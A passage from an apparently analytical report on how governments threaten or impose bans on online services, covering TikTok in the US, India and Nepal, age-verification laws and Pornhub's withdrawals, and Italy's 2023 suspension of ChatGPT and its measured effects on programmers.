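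TikTok shut down its US service on the night of 18 January, shortly before the law took effect. It told users that Trump had indicated he would work on a solution. The Biden White House called the shutdown a stunt, since it had already said it would not enforce the law. Oracle and Akamai, which carried TikTok's traffic, restored service after about half a day, while Trump was still president-elect, with only his public and private assurances to rely on. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until mid-February.

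Some users had already left for RedNote, another Chinese app, which reportedly gained 700,000 American users in two days. The law named only ByteDance and its affiliates, so to reach RedNote the president would have had to designate it as a threat and then wait another 270 days. If the ban had lasted, it might have moved part of TikTok's audience to an app with the same problem. (The designation procedure covers only apps on which users see each other's posts, so it would probably not reach an ordinary chatbot.)

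On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He signed three more orders extending the delay in April, June and September 2025. A fifth order, on 25 September, approved a sale in principle and added 120 days. None of the first four included the certifications Congress required. Together, the five orders delayed enforcement for a little over a year, about four times the longest delay the law allowed.

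The orders alone would not have protected Apple or Oracle from a later president, because the government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. The Justice Department therefore wrote to the companies individually. In its letter to Apple, which it published, the department said that Apple had broken no law and that the United States was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against the company. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that Amazon, Microsoft, T-Mobile and several others also received letters.

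According to the letters, the law should not be read to interfere with the president's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Rozenshtein, a law professor who had defended the ban from the start, objected in *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025) that this reading would let a president nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient. He later wrote that he had been right about the law but wrong about the institutions. He also blames Congress, which held no hearings on the delays. In his account, Republicans would not cross Trump, and Democrats, who had lost ground with young voters, did not want to anger TikTok's users. Trump had come to believe that TikTok helped him win in 2024.

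The companies, whose lawyers could read the statute as well as he could, surprised Rozenshtein most. Considering only the fines, their decision to disobey the law looks reckless, but obeying it would have meant defying the incoming president, who could hurt them in many other ways. Oracle had a further reason to please him because it was a likely buyer of TikTok.

The condition given earlier for carrying out a ban treats the state as a single decision-maker. In the TikTok case, Congress made the threat but left it to a president who did not want the ban to carry it out. Congress tried to limit delays, but it gave enforcement power to the attorney general, who works for the president. A company assessing such a threat needs to know who will be in charge of enforcement when the deadline arrives.

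### What the ownership deal changed

The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the last delay ran out. A new joint venture took over content moderation and the security of TikTok's American data, apps and algorithm. The announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists the owners. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, a group of mostly American investors holds about 35%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just below the legal limit. Americans have a majority on the seven-member board, though TikTok's global chief executive also has a seat.

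The venture stores American users' data in Oracle's cloud and retrains the recommendation algorithm on that data. TikTok's global business still runs advertising, e-commerce and marketing in the United States, and manages the links that let Americans see foreign videos and reach foreign viewers.

Trump's order, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025), found that the plan met both parts of the legal test because ByteDance would own less than 20% and the venture would control the algorithm, the code and content moderation. ITIF agrees that the sale removed the data risk, but says there was never any evidence that TikTok had abused its position. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the American version of TikTok no longer posed the risks that had led to an earlier ban on the app on government phones. The White House budget director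 then lifted that ban in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026). However, the legal opinion relied on a letter to the government from the joint venture's own general counsel.

Critics focus on the algorithm. ByteDance still owns it and licenses it to the venture, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Power Play Over TikTok Did Nothing to Protect Americans*. The think tank FDD (2026), which takes a hard line on China, argues that Beijing can still influence what the app shows and that worries about data storage remain. In *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Center for American Progress doubts that the arrangement satisfies the ban on operational relationships. It also asks how the government chose the buyers, since the reported price of $14 billion was far below analysts' valuations and others had reportedly offered more.

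Investors in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026, and a whistleblower then sought to join them. Their filing, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), alleges that ByteDance can still push propaganda to American users and take their data. The people making these allegations stand to gain if TikTok loses, but there is little public evidence to test their claims. Four months after the sale, Senator Edward Markey complained in *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026) that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards. He had criticised the law as rushed, so he was not simply defending it.

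The deal probably did more to protect data than to remove Chinese influence over content. American control of the servers, with Oracle checking the code, makes it harder for ByteDance to extract data. But a licensed algorithm and a shared advertising business seem hard to reconcile with a law that prohibits any operational relationship and specifically mentions the algorithm. The law let the president, who wanted the deal, decide whether it complied.

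It is also unclear how much the threat of a ban achieved. ByteDance sold most of a business it had fought for years to keep, but ITIF and Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, both point out that the safeguards closely resemble Project Texas. ITIF says the main gain over the 2022 offer is the venture's independence from TikTok, and the main loss is continuing supervision by the federal committee that reviews foreign investments. That loss may be smaller than ITIF suggests, because Trump's order provided for an agreement between the committee and some of the investors and let the attorney general check compliance.

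### India

On 15 June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on the countries' disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. Two weeks later the Indian government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, using a power to block online content in the interest of national security. It said the apps were sending Indians' data abroad without authorisation. Almost at once, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their Indian app stores and TikTok stopped serving users in India.

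TikTok had more users in India than in any other country outside China. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) sampled videos from around the world and found that more than 40% of those from early 2019 came from India. India's share fell rapidly with the ban. Part of the fall must reflect TikTok's growth in other countries, and the sample leaves out people who only watched. Still, nothing suggests that Indians kept using TikTok as widely as Russians kept using Telegram. TikTok did not try to evade the ban, so the state did not need good filters.

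India's government sent the companies a long questionnaire about their data practices and, unsatisfied with the answers, made the ban permanent in January 2021. It never published a list of changes that would have let TikTok return. The ban was therefore closer to a punishment of China than to a threat meant to change a company's conduct. It is better evidence about whether a ban can last than about whether threatening one makes companies comply.

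Indian apps such as Roposo and Chingari gained millions of users within days of the ban, and new ones, including Moj and Josh, appeared soon afterwards. Instagram launched its short-video feature, Reels, in India nine days after the ban, and YouTube began testing Shorts there in September. The consultancy RedSeer estimated in October 2020 that Indian apps had recaptured about 40% of TikTok's market. Instagram and YouTube took much of the rest and later overtook most of the Indian apps.

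The ban hurt creators more than viewers. Creators with a following on other apps could move part of their TikTok audience there, but many of TikTok's Indian stars came from small towns and had built their audience on TikTok alone. They had to start again on Instagram, whose users were more often urban and well-off. These creators were scattered, had no organisation to speak for them, and lost their audience at a time when much of the public wanted to boycott Chinese goods. Digital-rights groups objected to the secrecy of the blocking orders, while opposition parties mostly complained that the government was too soft on China.

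This substitution was close to ideal for the Indian government. Its stated concern was that data was going to China, and most users moved to Indian or American apps. In August 2025, when TikTok's website briefly loaded for some people in India, officials quickly denied that they had lifted the ban.

### Nepal

Nepal also imposed a ban on TikTok alone in November 2023, saying that the app disturbed social harmony. *Regulating Social Media* (2025) surveyed 108 Nepali users. During the ban, more than 80% of them used Instagram and more than half used Facebook, and many found that short videos on those platforms served much the same purpose. Some missed TikTok's recommendations, and one regretted that small creators had disappeared from the digital world. The survey is too small to represent the country, but its results are consistent with what happened in India. Nepal lifted the ban in August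 2024, after TikTok accepted conditions that included registering with the government.

Nepal's next demand covered every large platform. In late August 2025, after a Supreme Court ruling on unregistered platforms, the cabinet gave social media companies seven days to register, name a local contact and appoint someone to handle complaints. TikTok, Viber and a few smaller services had registered, but Meta, Google and X had not. On 4 September the government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X.

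The companies had little reason to register quickly. Nepal has about 30 million people, most of them poor, so companies earn very little advertising revenue there, and a company that registered might soon have to accept similar terms in larger countries. The threat of a block was therefore weak, even apart from what a block would do to the government.

The block cut off the apps Nepalis had turned to when TikTok was unavailable. It also cut off calls to relatives abroad. Millions of Nepalis work overseas, mainly in the Gulf states, Malaysia and India, and send home money worth more than a quarter of the country's output. Many families relied on WhatsApp and Messenger to talk to them. Proton VPN, a Swiss provider, reported that sign-ups from Nepal rose by several thousand per cent within days. Such percentages start from a small base, so they are better evidence of how much people wanted to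 get around the block than of how many did.

On 8 September thousands of young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police opened fire, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the block the same night. On 9 September crowds burned parliament, the Supreme Court and politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

The protesters' anger predated the social media ban, though foreign headlines often blamed the ban for the protests. About one in five young Nepalis was unemployed. For weeks before the ban, people had been posting pictures of politicians' children, labelled "nepo kids", with luxury cars and designer handbags, and asking who had paid for the luxuries. Much of this circulated on TikTok, which stayed online throughout and helped protesters organise. Many protesters saw the ban as an attempt to silence the campaign,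 though the registration rules it enforced dated from 2023.

The order of events is the best evidence of how much the ban mattered. The worst destruction came after the killings and a day after the ban was lifted, which suggests the ban was not the main grievance. A month later, youth protests over water and power cuts brought down Madagascar's president without a social media ban to set them off. Nepal's ban probably determined when the protests began and how many people joined on the first day. But the protesters were angry about corruption and unemployment, and the police shootings escalated the protest until the government fell.

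### Why India could afford its ban

| | India, 2020 | United States, 2025 | Nepal, 2023–24 | Nepal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state targeted | 59 Chinese apps | ByteDance's apps | TikTok | 26 platforms |
| Main alternatives left | Instagram, YouTube, Indian apps | Instagram, YouTube | Instagram, Facebook, YouTube | TikTok, Viber |
| Owner seen as a foreign adversary | Yes | Yes | No | No |
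| Time between decision and ban | Hours | 270 days | Hours | About ten days |
| Result | Still in force five years later | Half a day offline, then no enforcement | Lifted after nine months on conditions | Lifted within five days |

The number of services a government bans at once is a poor guide to the backlash. India banned more than twice as many as Nepal did in 2025 but met less resistance, probably in large part because Indians still had substitutes, whereas Nepal removed the leading apps for video, messaging and news together. Nepal's earlier ban on TikTok is a closer comparison because it began less than two years before the 2025 ban. People tolerated the loss of TikTok for nine months, and the company reached an agreement with the government. Substitutes probably explain much of the difference between the two Nepali bans, but not all of it, because the political mood had worsened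 by 2025.

A ban is easier to justify when a foreign adversary owns the app, and in India Chinese ownership made opposition look unpatriotic. But Nepal's first ban shows that a government can ban an app without this justification, and the American case shows that having it doesn't guarantee a ban will be carried out. The United States did not go through with its ban, even though TikTok also had good substitutes and was the single main target. American concern rested on classified briefings about what China might do, whereas India acted soon after 20 of its soldiers died in a clash with Chinese troops.

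The American ban also came slowly and involved many decision-makers. India's government imposed its ban within hours of deciding on it, before users could organise. American users, creators and investors had nine months to lobby, with an election in the middle. Courts would have made an overnight ban very hard in the United States, as Trump found in 2020, and there was good reason to give ByteDance time to sell. But a long deadline also gives a company time to find allies.

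A ban that takes effect quickly is also easier for a government to keep in place, because users settle on other apps. By the end of 2020 most Indians who wanted short videos had found another app, and few had much reason to campaign for TikTok's return. Americans never had to switch, so at every new deadline 170 million people stood to lose an app they still used.

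## Age-verification laws and the sites that withdrew

Since 2023, half of the American states and the United Kingdom have required pornography websites to check that their visitors are adults. Aylo, the Canadian company that owns Pornhub, has blocked local users in most of these places. Its two largest rivals in America ignored the laws and stayed open. The laws therefore help show what a rule achieves when the best-known company in a market withdraws and others keep operating without complying.

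### The American laws

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on 1 January 2023 and became the model for other states' laws. Websites on which more than a third of the material is pornographic must check visitors' ages against government identification or through a commercial service, and face fines of up to $5,000 a day if they don't. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in June 2025, which removed the main constitutional doubt about such laws.

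Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, where the state's system confirms to a site only that a visitor is over 18. It also stayed in Ohio, where it says the law does not apply to it. In other states with age-verification laws, complying generally meant collecting identity documents or face scans, and Pornhub blocked all visitors, including adults. When it left Texas in March 2024, the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, said "good riddance" to companies that would not comply.

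XVideos and XNXX, which belong to a Czech company, made no changes. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) suggests that Pornhub left because it was the industry's most visible company and wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in 2020 over videos of child abuse. These two rivals were less well known and relied on the difficulty of enforcing a state law against a foreign company. Florida has since sued both.

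### What people searched for

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the response using Google Trends data from January 2022 to October 2024. Google Trends shows how often people in a state search for a term, on a scale where 100 is the busiest week.

Lang and colleagues used synthetic control to separate a law's effect on searches from everything else that changed, which a simple before-and-after comparison would mix together. For Louisiana, they weighted the states without a law so that their combined searches tracked Louisiana's as closely as possible over the year before its law began. After that, the weighted average served as an estimate of Louisiana's searches without the law, and the gap between this estimate and its actual searches was the estimated effect. Other states' laws began at different times, so the researchers used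 a generalised version for the whole group. It estimates the trends that states have in common and how strongly each state followed them before its law, then projects what searches would have been without the law.

| Search term | Change in points, with 95% interval | Change over three months |
|---|---|---|
| "pornhub" (complied or withdrew) | −33.8 (−35.0 to −32.6) | −51% |
| "xvideos" (ignored the laws) | +27.9 (26.8 to 30.4) | +48.1% |
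| "vpn" | +13.3 (10.0 to 16.7) | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +3.5 (2.8 to 4.6) | +4.3% |

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses after a first look at Louisiana. They later ran 3,200 variations of the analysis with different dates, methods and groups of states. The direction of the effect matched their prediction in at least 98% of the variations for three of the terms and in 81% for "vpn". The exceptions all measured the effect from the date a law passed instead of the date it came into force. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same headline estimates.

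Searches for Pornhub fell by more than searches for XVideos rose, because people had searched for Pornhub about three times as often. For every 400 earlier searches for the two sites, Pornhub lost about 153 and XVideos gained about 48, a net fall of roughly a quarter.

The Louisiana results may help explain why Aylo left other states. Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana and checked ages, but searches for it still fell by about 35 points. That is about the same as the average fall across all the states, most of which Pornhub had left. The comparison is rough, but an age check seems to have put off about as many people as a block. The conditions for compliance given earlier could not explain withdrawal because, in the invented example, a company that complied kept its customers. If complying drives most of them away, a company loses little more by leaving, and it avoids the expense and legal risk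 of running the checks.

Search data are an incomplete measure of site and VPN use. People who know a site's address don't need to search for it, and people who already have a VPN have no reason to search for one again. In Texas, VPN searches quadrupled within hours of Pornhub's announcement and then declined, according to ABC17 News' *Searches for VPNs spike in Texas after Pornhub pulls out*, but the decline does not mean that people stopped using VPNs. Google Trends also locates people by their IP address, so it counts a Texan whose VPN runs through New York as a New Yorker. It also cannot distinguish children, whom the laws are meant to protect, from adults.

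### Where the users went

Brown and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American adults. The company that runs the panel knows where its members live, so it can still see their visits and assign them to the right state when they use a VPN. The researchers compared how much time members spent on pornography sites in states that Pornhub had just left and in states where it was still available.

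Time on Pornhub fell by 54%. The rest was presumably VPN use, since the site was blocked, though the researchers could not observe VPNs directly. They then worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest pornography sites:

- About 50 hours had been on sites that never complied, and stayed there.
- About 30 hours continued on the complying sites through VPNs.
- About 10 hours moved from complying sites to non-complying ones.
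- About 10 hours stopped.

The overall reduction of 10% is much smaller than the fall of a quarter in searches for the two leading sites, partly because searches overstate Pornhub's importance. Pornhub had three times as many searches as XVideos, but panel members spent less than 1.5 times as long on it as on XVideos. The panel data are also limited, because they exclude private browsing and 87% of the devices are desktop computers, while most people watch pornography on their phones.

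Sites that ignored the law gained about a fifth more traffic as users left the sites that obeyed it. Their share of the remaining browsing time rose from half to two-thirds. If a state enforces a rule only against companies that are easy to find and care about their reputation, it can move users to less careful suppliers. The same might happen if a government excluded one AI model and left similar ones available. Selective enforcement also gives the remaining companies a reason not to comply, since they would lose the visitors they have just gained.

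Sites that don't comply are not necessarily worse in other respects. Pornhub now describes itself as well moderated, but it tightened its controls only after the scandal of 2020. Brown and colleagues also did not find much movement to obscure websites. Almost all the users who switched went to XVideos and XNXX, which were already among the largest sites in the country.

### Aylo in Britain

The UK's Online Safety Act has required sites that carry pornography to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Aylo complied at first, then from 2 February 2026 shut out everyone in the UK who had not already proved their age.

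Aylo said that the rules had "diverted traffic to darker, unregulated corners" of the internet (AFP's *Pornhub owner to block new UK users users, citing minors' protection* (2026)) and that it would no longer take part in a "failed system" (Hall, in *Pornhub to restrict access for UK users from next week*). It wants phones and computers to check a user's age once and pass the result to every site. This would benefit Aylo commercially by sparing it the checks that drive its visitors away. It would also make VPNs less useful, because the check would be tied to the device, but users could still move to a site that ignored it.

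Apple began checking ages on British iPhones and iPads in spring 2026, and in May Aylo reopened Pornhub to people using those devices. It was the first time Aylo had returned to a market it had restricted over an age-verification law, according to 404 Media's *UK iPhone and iPad Users Can Watch Porn Again*. Ofcom replied that sites, not device makers, were responsible for keeping children out (Figueiredo, 2026, *Pornhub reopens UK access via Apple age checks*). In September Ofcom began investigating whether Pornhub's checks met the legal standard.

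Aylo's departure put little pressure on Ofcom, because the regulator treats a site that blocks British users as having dealt with the problem. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) reports that the regulator had investigated the providers of 88 pornography services by July, and that 73% of those services had either introduced checks or blocked the UK.

Some users in Britain also appear to have switched to sites without age checks. Ofcom found that many sites with checks had lost traffic sharply while some without them had grown. At the end of January 2026, 77 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages and another 7 blocked British users, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). By June, 64 checked ages and 10 blocked British users, so the number doing neither had risen from 16 to 26. Some sites may have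 dropped their checks, but because the list ranks sites by popularity, sites without checks had probably also climbed it.

VPN use also surged. By Ofcom's count, daily users of VPN apps roughly doubled to about 1.4 million in August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. Few pornography sites try to stop VPN users. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 of these sites through two commercial VPN services. One site blocked both services, and two others checked visitors' ages regardless of their apparent location.

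### Ofcom's powers against sites that ignore it

Ofcom has found it hard to collect its fines. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines under the Act on 11 providers, not all of them pornography companies. The fines totalled over £7 million, of which two providers had paid £135,000 between them, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee (Griffiths, 2026). Most of the companies are abroad and have no British assets to seize.

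Many of them still changed their behaviour. Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive told MPs that four of the offenders had blocked British users and three were carrying on unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). One pornography site, Xgroovy, introduced age checks around the time Ofcom fined it £730,000 in September 2026. But Ofcom had taken almost a year to get that far, according to its record of the case, while the site ignored its requests for information. Xgroovy had not paid by the date of Griffiths's letter, and if it never does, it will have had about a year of extra visitors without paying a fine.

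If a site keeps operating without complying, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures". A service restriction order requires payment firms, advertising networks and similar companies to stop serving the site. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to cut it off. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can seek an access restriction order only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or would probably fail to.

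No court is known to have granted either. Ofcom came closest to seeking an order in May 2026, after it fined a suicide forum £950,000 and found that the forum's block on British users did not work. It gave the forum ten working days to comply and said it was preparing to ask for an order. The deadline passed without a public update, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026). To most pornography sites, the threat of an order must therefore look remote, though some may have complied to avoid becoming the first case.

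To get a court order against a site, Ofcom must show that the site is still breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine does not count. A site can therefore ignore the rules until Ofcom is ready to go to court, then add age checks or block British users and leave the fine unpaid. Griffiths asked for the power to seek orders over unpaid fines and against sites that have stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again. He also wanted a lower threshold for urgent orders, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site.

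These changes would make the threat more credible, but they would apply well beyond pornography. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, notes that the government expected the Act to cover about 100,000 providers worldwide, and that 80% of the 25,000 British ones would have fewer than ten employees. He argues that providers must be able to predict what the law requires, which is harder if the regulator can act quickly on suspicion. Faster action against American sites could also bring retaliation. Two bills in Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators that try to censor them.

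### The effect on children

Supporters of age checks can fairly reply that the laws are meant for children. An adult who uses a VPN to avoid showing a passport does not defeat that purpose, so even a 10% fall in adults' viewing could accompany a much larger fall in children's. Substitution is also a limited objection to this argument, because neither Pornhub nor XVideos checked ages before the laws. A child who moves from one to the other is worse off only if the second site shows worse material.

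The American evidence on children is indirect and mixed. Brown and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, and teenagers may behave similarly. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, so children may have accounted for some of the lost viewing.

Ofcom has more direct evidence, from software that monitored the browsing of children aged 8 to 14. About 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those reached only sites with age checks. Eighty-seven percent of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Ofcom takes this as a sign that the checks deter children, but acknowledges that some may have been moving quickly between sites to find one without a check. It gives no matching figure from before July 2025, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

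Many of the children arrived through search engines. Ofcom found that 33% of first-page results on Google and 54% on Bing led to pornography sites with no age check or other protection. Search engines would be a useful place to restrict access, because Google and Microsoft have British assets and a reputation to protect, while many of the sites have neither. The Act does not require search engines to check ages before showing such results, but Ofcom says both companies will work with it to make the sites harder to find.

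## Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT almost immediately, as Pornhub's owner later blocked users in Texas. It restored access four weeks later, after meeting most of the Garante's conditions. Because other Europeans kept access throughout, several economists have since used the suspension to estimate what a country loses when an AI service becomes unavailable.

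### The order and the geoblock

On 20 March a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, and OpenAI warned 440 people in Italy that they might be affected. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI, the authority opened an inquiry after reading about the leak in the press and soon had wider concerns. OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data and seemed to have no legal basis for training its models on it. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI said the service was for people over 13.

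All of these were possible breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Garante's president used an emergency procedure to impose a temporary limit on data processing. The order did not require internet providers or app stores to do anything. But OpenAI could not run ChatGPT for Italians without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy.

OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU at the time, so the Garante might have struggled to collect a fine, as Ofcom has. However, OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order, and had begun preparing it before the leak. Because OpenAI was about to open a European office, it could not ignore European regulators as easily as the owner of XVideos ignored American states.

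Some Italian politicians disliked the suspension, including Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini, who called it disproportionate. But the Garante is independent, so ministers could not simply set its order aside the way President Trump set aside the TikTok law. Lost business or trade disputes might also make a government hesitate, but the Garante is not accountable for them.

### Nine conditions

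On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the limit if OpenAI took nine measures. The first seven were due by 30 April and the other two later. OpenAI reported on the first seven on 28 April, and ChatGPT came back the same day.

| What the Garante asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. A notice explaining how it trains on personal data, including data of people who do not use ChatGPT | Published one |
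| 2. A way for anyone in Italy to object to training on data about them | Added a form for Europeans |
| 3. A way to correct false information, or to delete it if correction was impossible | Took requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
| 4. A link to the notice before sign-up | Added it |
| 5. Consent or "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training on users' data, instead of the contract with them | Chose legitimate interest |
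| 6. An easy way for users to keep their conversations out of training | Added a form |
| 7. A gate to exclude minors by their declared age | Excluded under-13s, and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who said a parent agreed |
| 8. A plan for real age checks by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired the age-checking company Yoti, for Italy only |
| 9. An information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without agreeing them first |

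The last condition caused the most trouble. OpenAI's chief technology officer gave an interview to *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in that paper and in *La Stampa*. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not consulted it, and later judged OpenAI's further plans for newspapers and television unlikely to reach enough people. By then ChatGPT had been back for weeks and the Garante had lost most of its leverage, though it retained the power to fine the company and later used it.

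None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to withdraw its models or train new ones. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because a model needs some of it to learn how language works and to answer questions. More than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI also could not always correct a false statement about someone. When further training did not fix the error, OpenAI tried to keep that person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

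### Why OpenAI complied

The demands cost OpenAI little to meet. It answered the first seven in 17 days, mostly by writing notices, adding forms and changing its sign-up page. OpenAI lost little income from the suspension because its paid subscription was only two months old, but it had much more to lose in future growth in Italy and the rest of Europe.

Attention from other European regulators probably made OpenAI more willing to comply, although under the condition for compliance given earlier, such an audience is a reason to resist. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how the Spanish, Polish, French and several German authorities opened inquiries into ChatGPT that spring, and how European regulators formed a joint task force in April. If OpenAI had refused to comply, other countries might have copied the suspension. And because the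 same privacy law applies throughout the EU, OpenAI could answer many of the regulators' concerns with one set of changes. It offered its new opt-out form to people across the EU, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI would not have introduced the privacy notice, the opt-out or the age checks, or decided to establish itself in Europe, without pressure from regulators. That claim is too strong for the European office, which OpenAI was already setting up. OpenAI also says it had begun documenting its legal basis for training in January 2023. The Garante was not satisfied with that paperwork, but the suspension may have hastened some changes that were already coming. There is stronger evidence that the suspension led to the age checks, which OpenAI introduced only in Italy.

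The Garante suspended ChatGPT before setting any conditions, so the threat that worked was a continued suspension. Like Brazil's court in its dispute with X, the Garante told OpenAI what it had to do and allowed ChatGPT back once OpenAI had done most of it.

### The fine and the appeal

In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of several breaches from before the suspension. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. No other European authority had made a final decision under the GDPR about the launch of generative AI.

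OpenAI appealed to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the Garante's entire decision. The court upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority to decide the case, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

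Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator, which leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, after the Garante had opened its case but more than eight months before the fine. The GDPR has no explicit rule for cases already open at that point. The court relied on a non-binding 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless another regulator has already made a final decision.

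The Garante argued that this applied only to breaches that were still continuing. It had sent those breaches to Ireland and kept the cases it considered finished, such as OpenAI's failure to report the leak to it within 72 hours. OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish regulator and said it assumed the Italians would hear of it. The Garante pointed out that the board's opinion describes its subject as "mainly" continuing breaches, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court added that an authority would have to examine the substance of a breach to know whether it had finished, so it could not use that test to decide beforehand whether it had the right to examine the breach.

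Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them up (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Christakis and Monga (*Establish, Then Escape?*, 2026) doubt that it can, because its authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist until after the conduct had ended. If they are right, a foreign company could launch a service across Europe, wait to see which regulators object, and escape their fines by opening an office in a country of its choice. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

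OpenAI owes nothing for now. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) noted in June, but there is no known report that it has done so.

The judgment did not concern the power to suspend a service. The court noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another country's regulator leads. The GDPR limits such measures to three months, but ChatGPT's suspension had brought results within one month. The Garante took 19 months to impose the fine, which then stood for 16 months.

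### What programmers lost

Kreitmeir and Raschky have withdrawn the most quoted estimate of the suspension's economic harm, that Italian programmers' output fell by half. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the larger study that replaced their first version of April 2023, found no such fall.

Both versions use records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and a method called difference-in-differences. The researchers measured how Italians' activity changed when the ban began and subtracted the change among users in countries without a ban. The result is an estimate of the ban's effect, assuming the two groups would have changed in the same way without it.

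The first version followed the hourly output of over 8,000 professional users. Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The revised version covers more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, over the last four business days before the ban and the first four after it. It records whether each user produced any work on a given day, and about 23% did. The estimated effect of the ban on that share was a rise of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +2.1. If the share had halved, it would have fallen by nearly 12 points. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found no overall fall in how much users produced.

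The study found differences by experience. Users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom it treats as less experienced, became about 1.9 points more likely to produce any output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users showed no systematic change in overall output, though they resolved somewhat fewer reported problems.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT gave beginners faulty code that took time to repair. They cite an analysis in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people shown the answers missed the errors 39% of the time. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may also have distracted the beginners. The beginners' gain was only marginally significant on the main measure and shrank after two days, so it is less certain than the absence of a large loss.

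The sample, the unit of time and the measure of output all changed between the two versions, and any of these changes might explain why the 50% fall disappeared. The fall was hard to believe from the start because ChatGPT was four months old, many programmers did not yet use it, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy. Any citation of the figure should mention that it covered two days and that the same researchers did not find it again in a sample more than four times as large.

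Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that four days are too few to judge software work because it goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. They studied 88,022 open-source developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to add code to a project, by 6.4%. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, reviews, discussions and reports of problems rose by 9.6%.

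| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, revised | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
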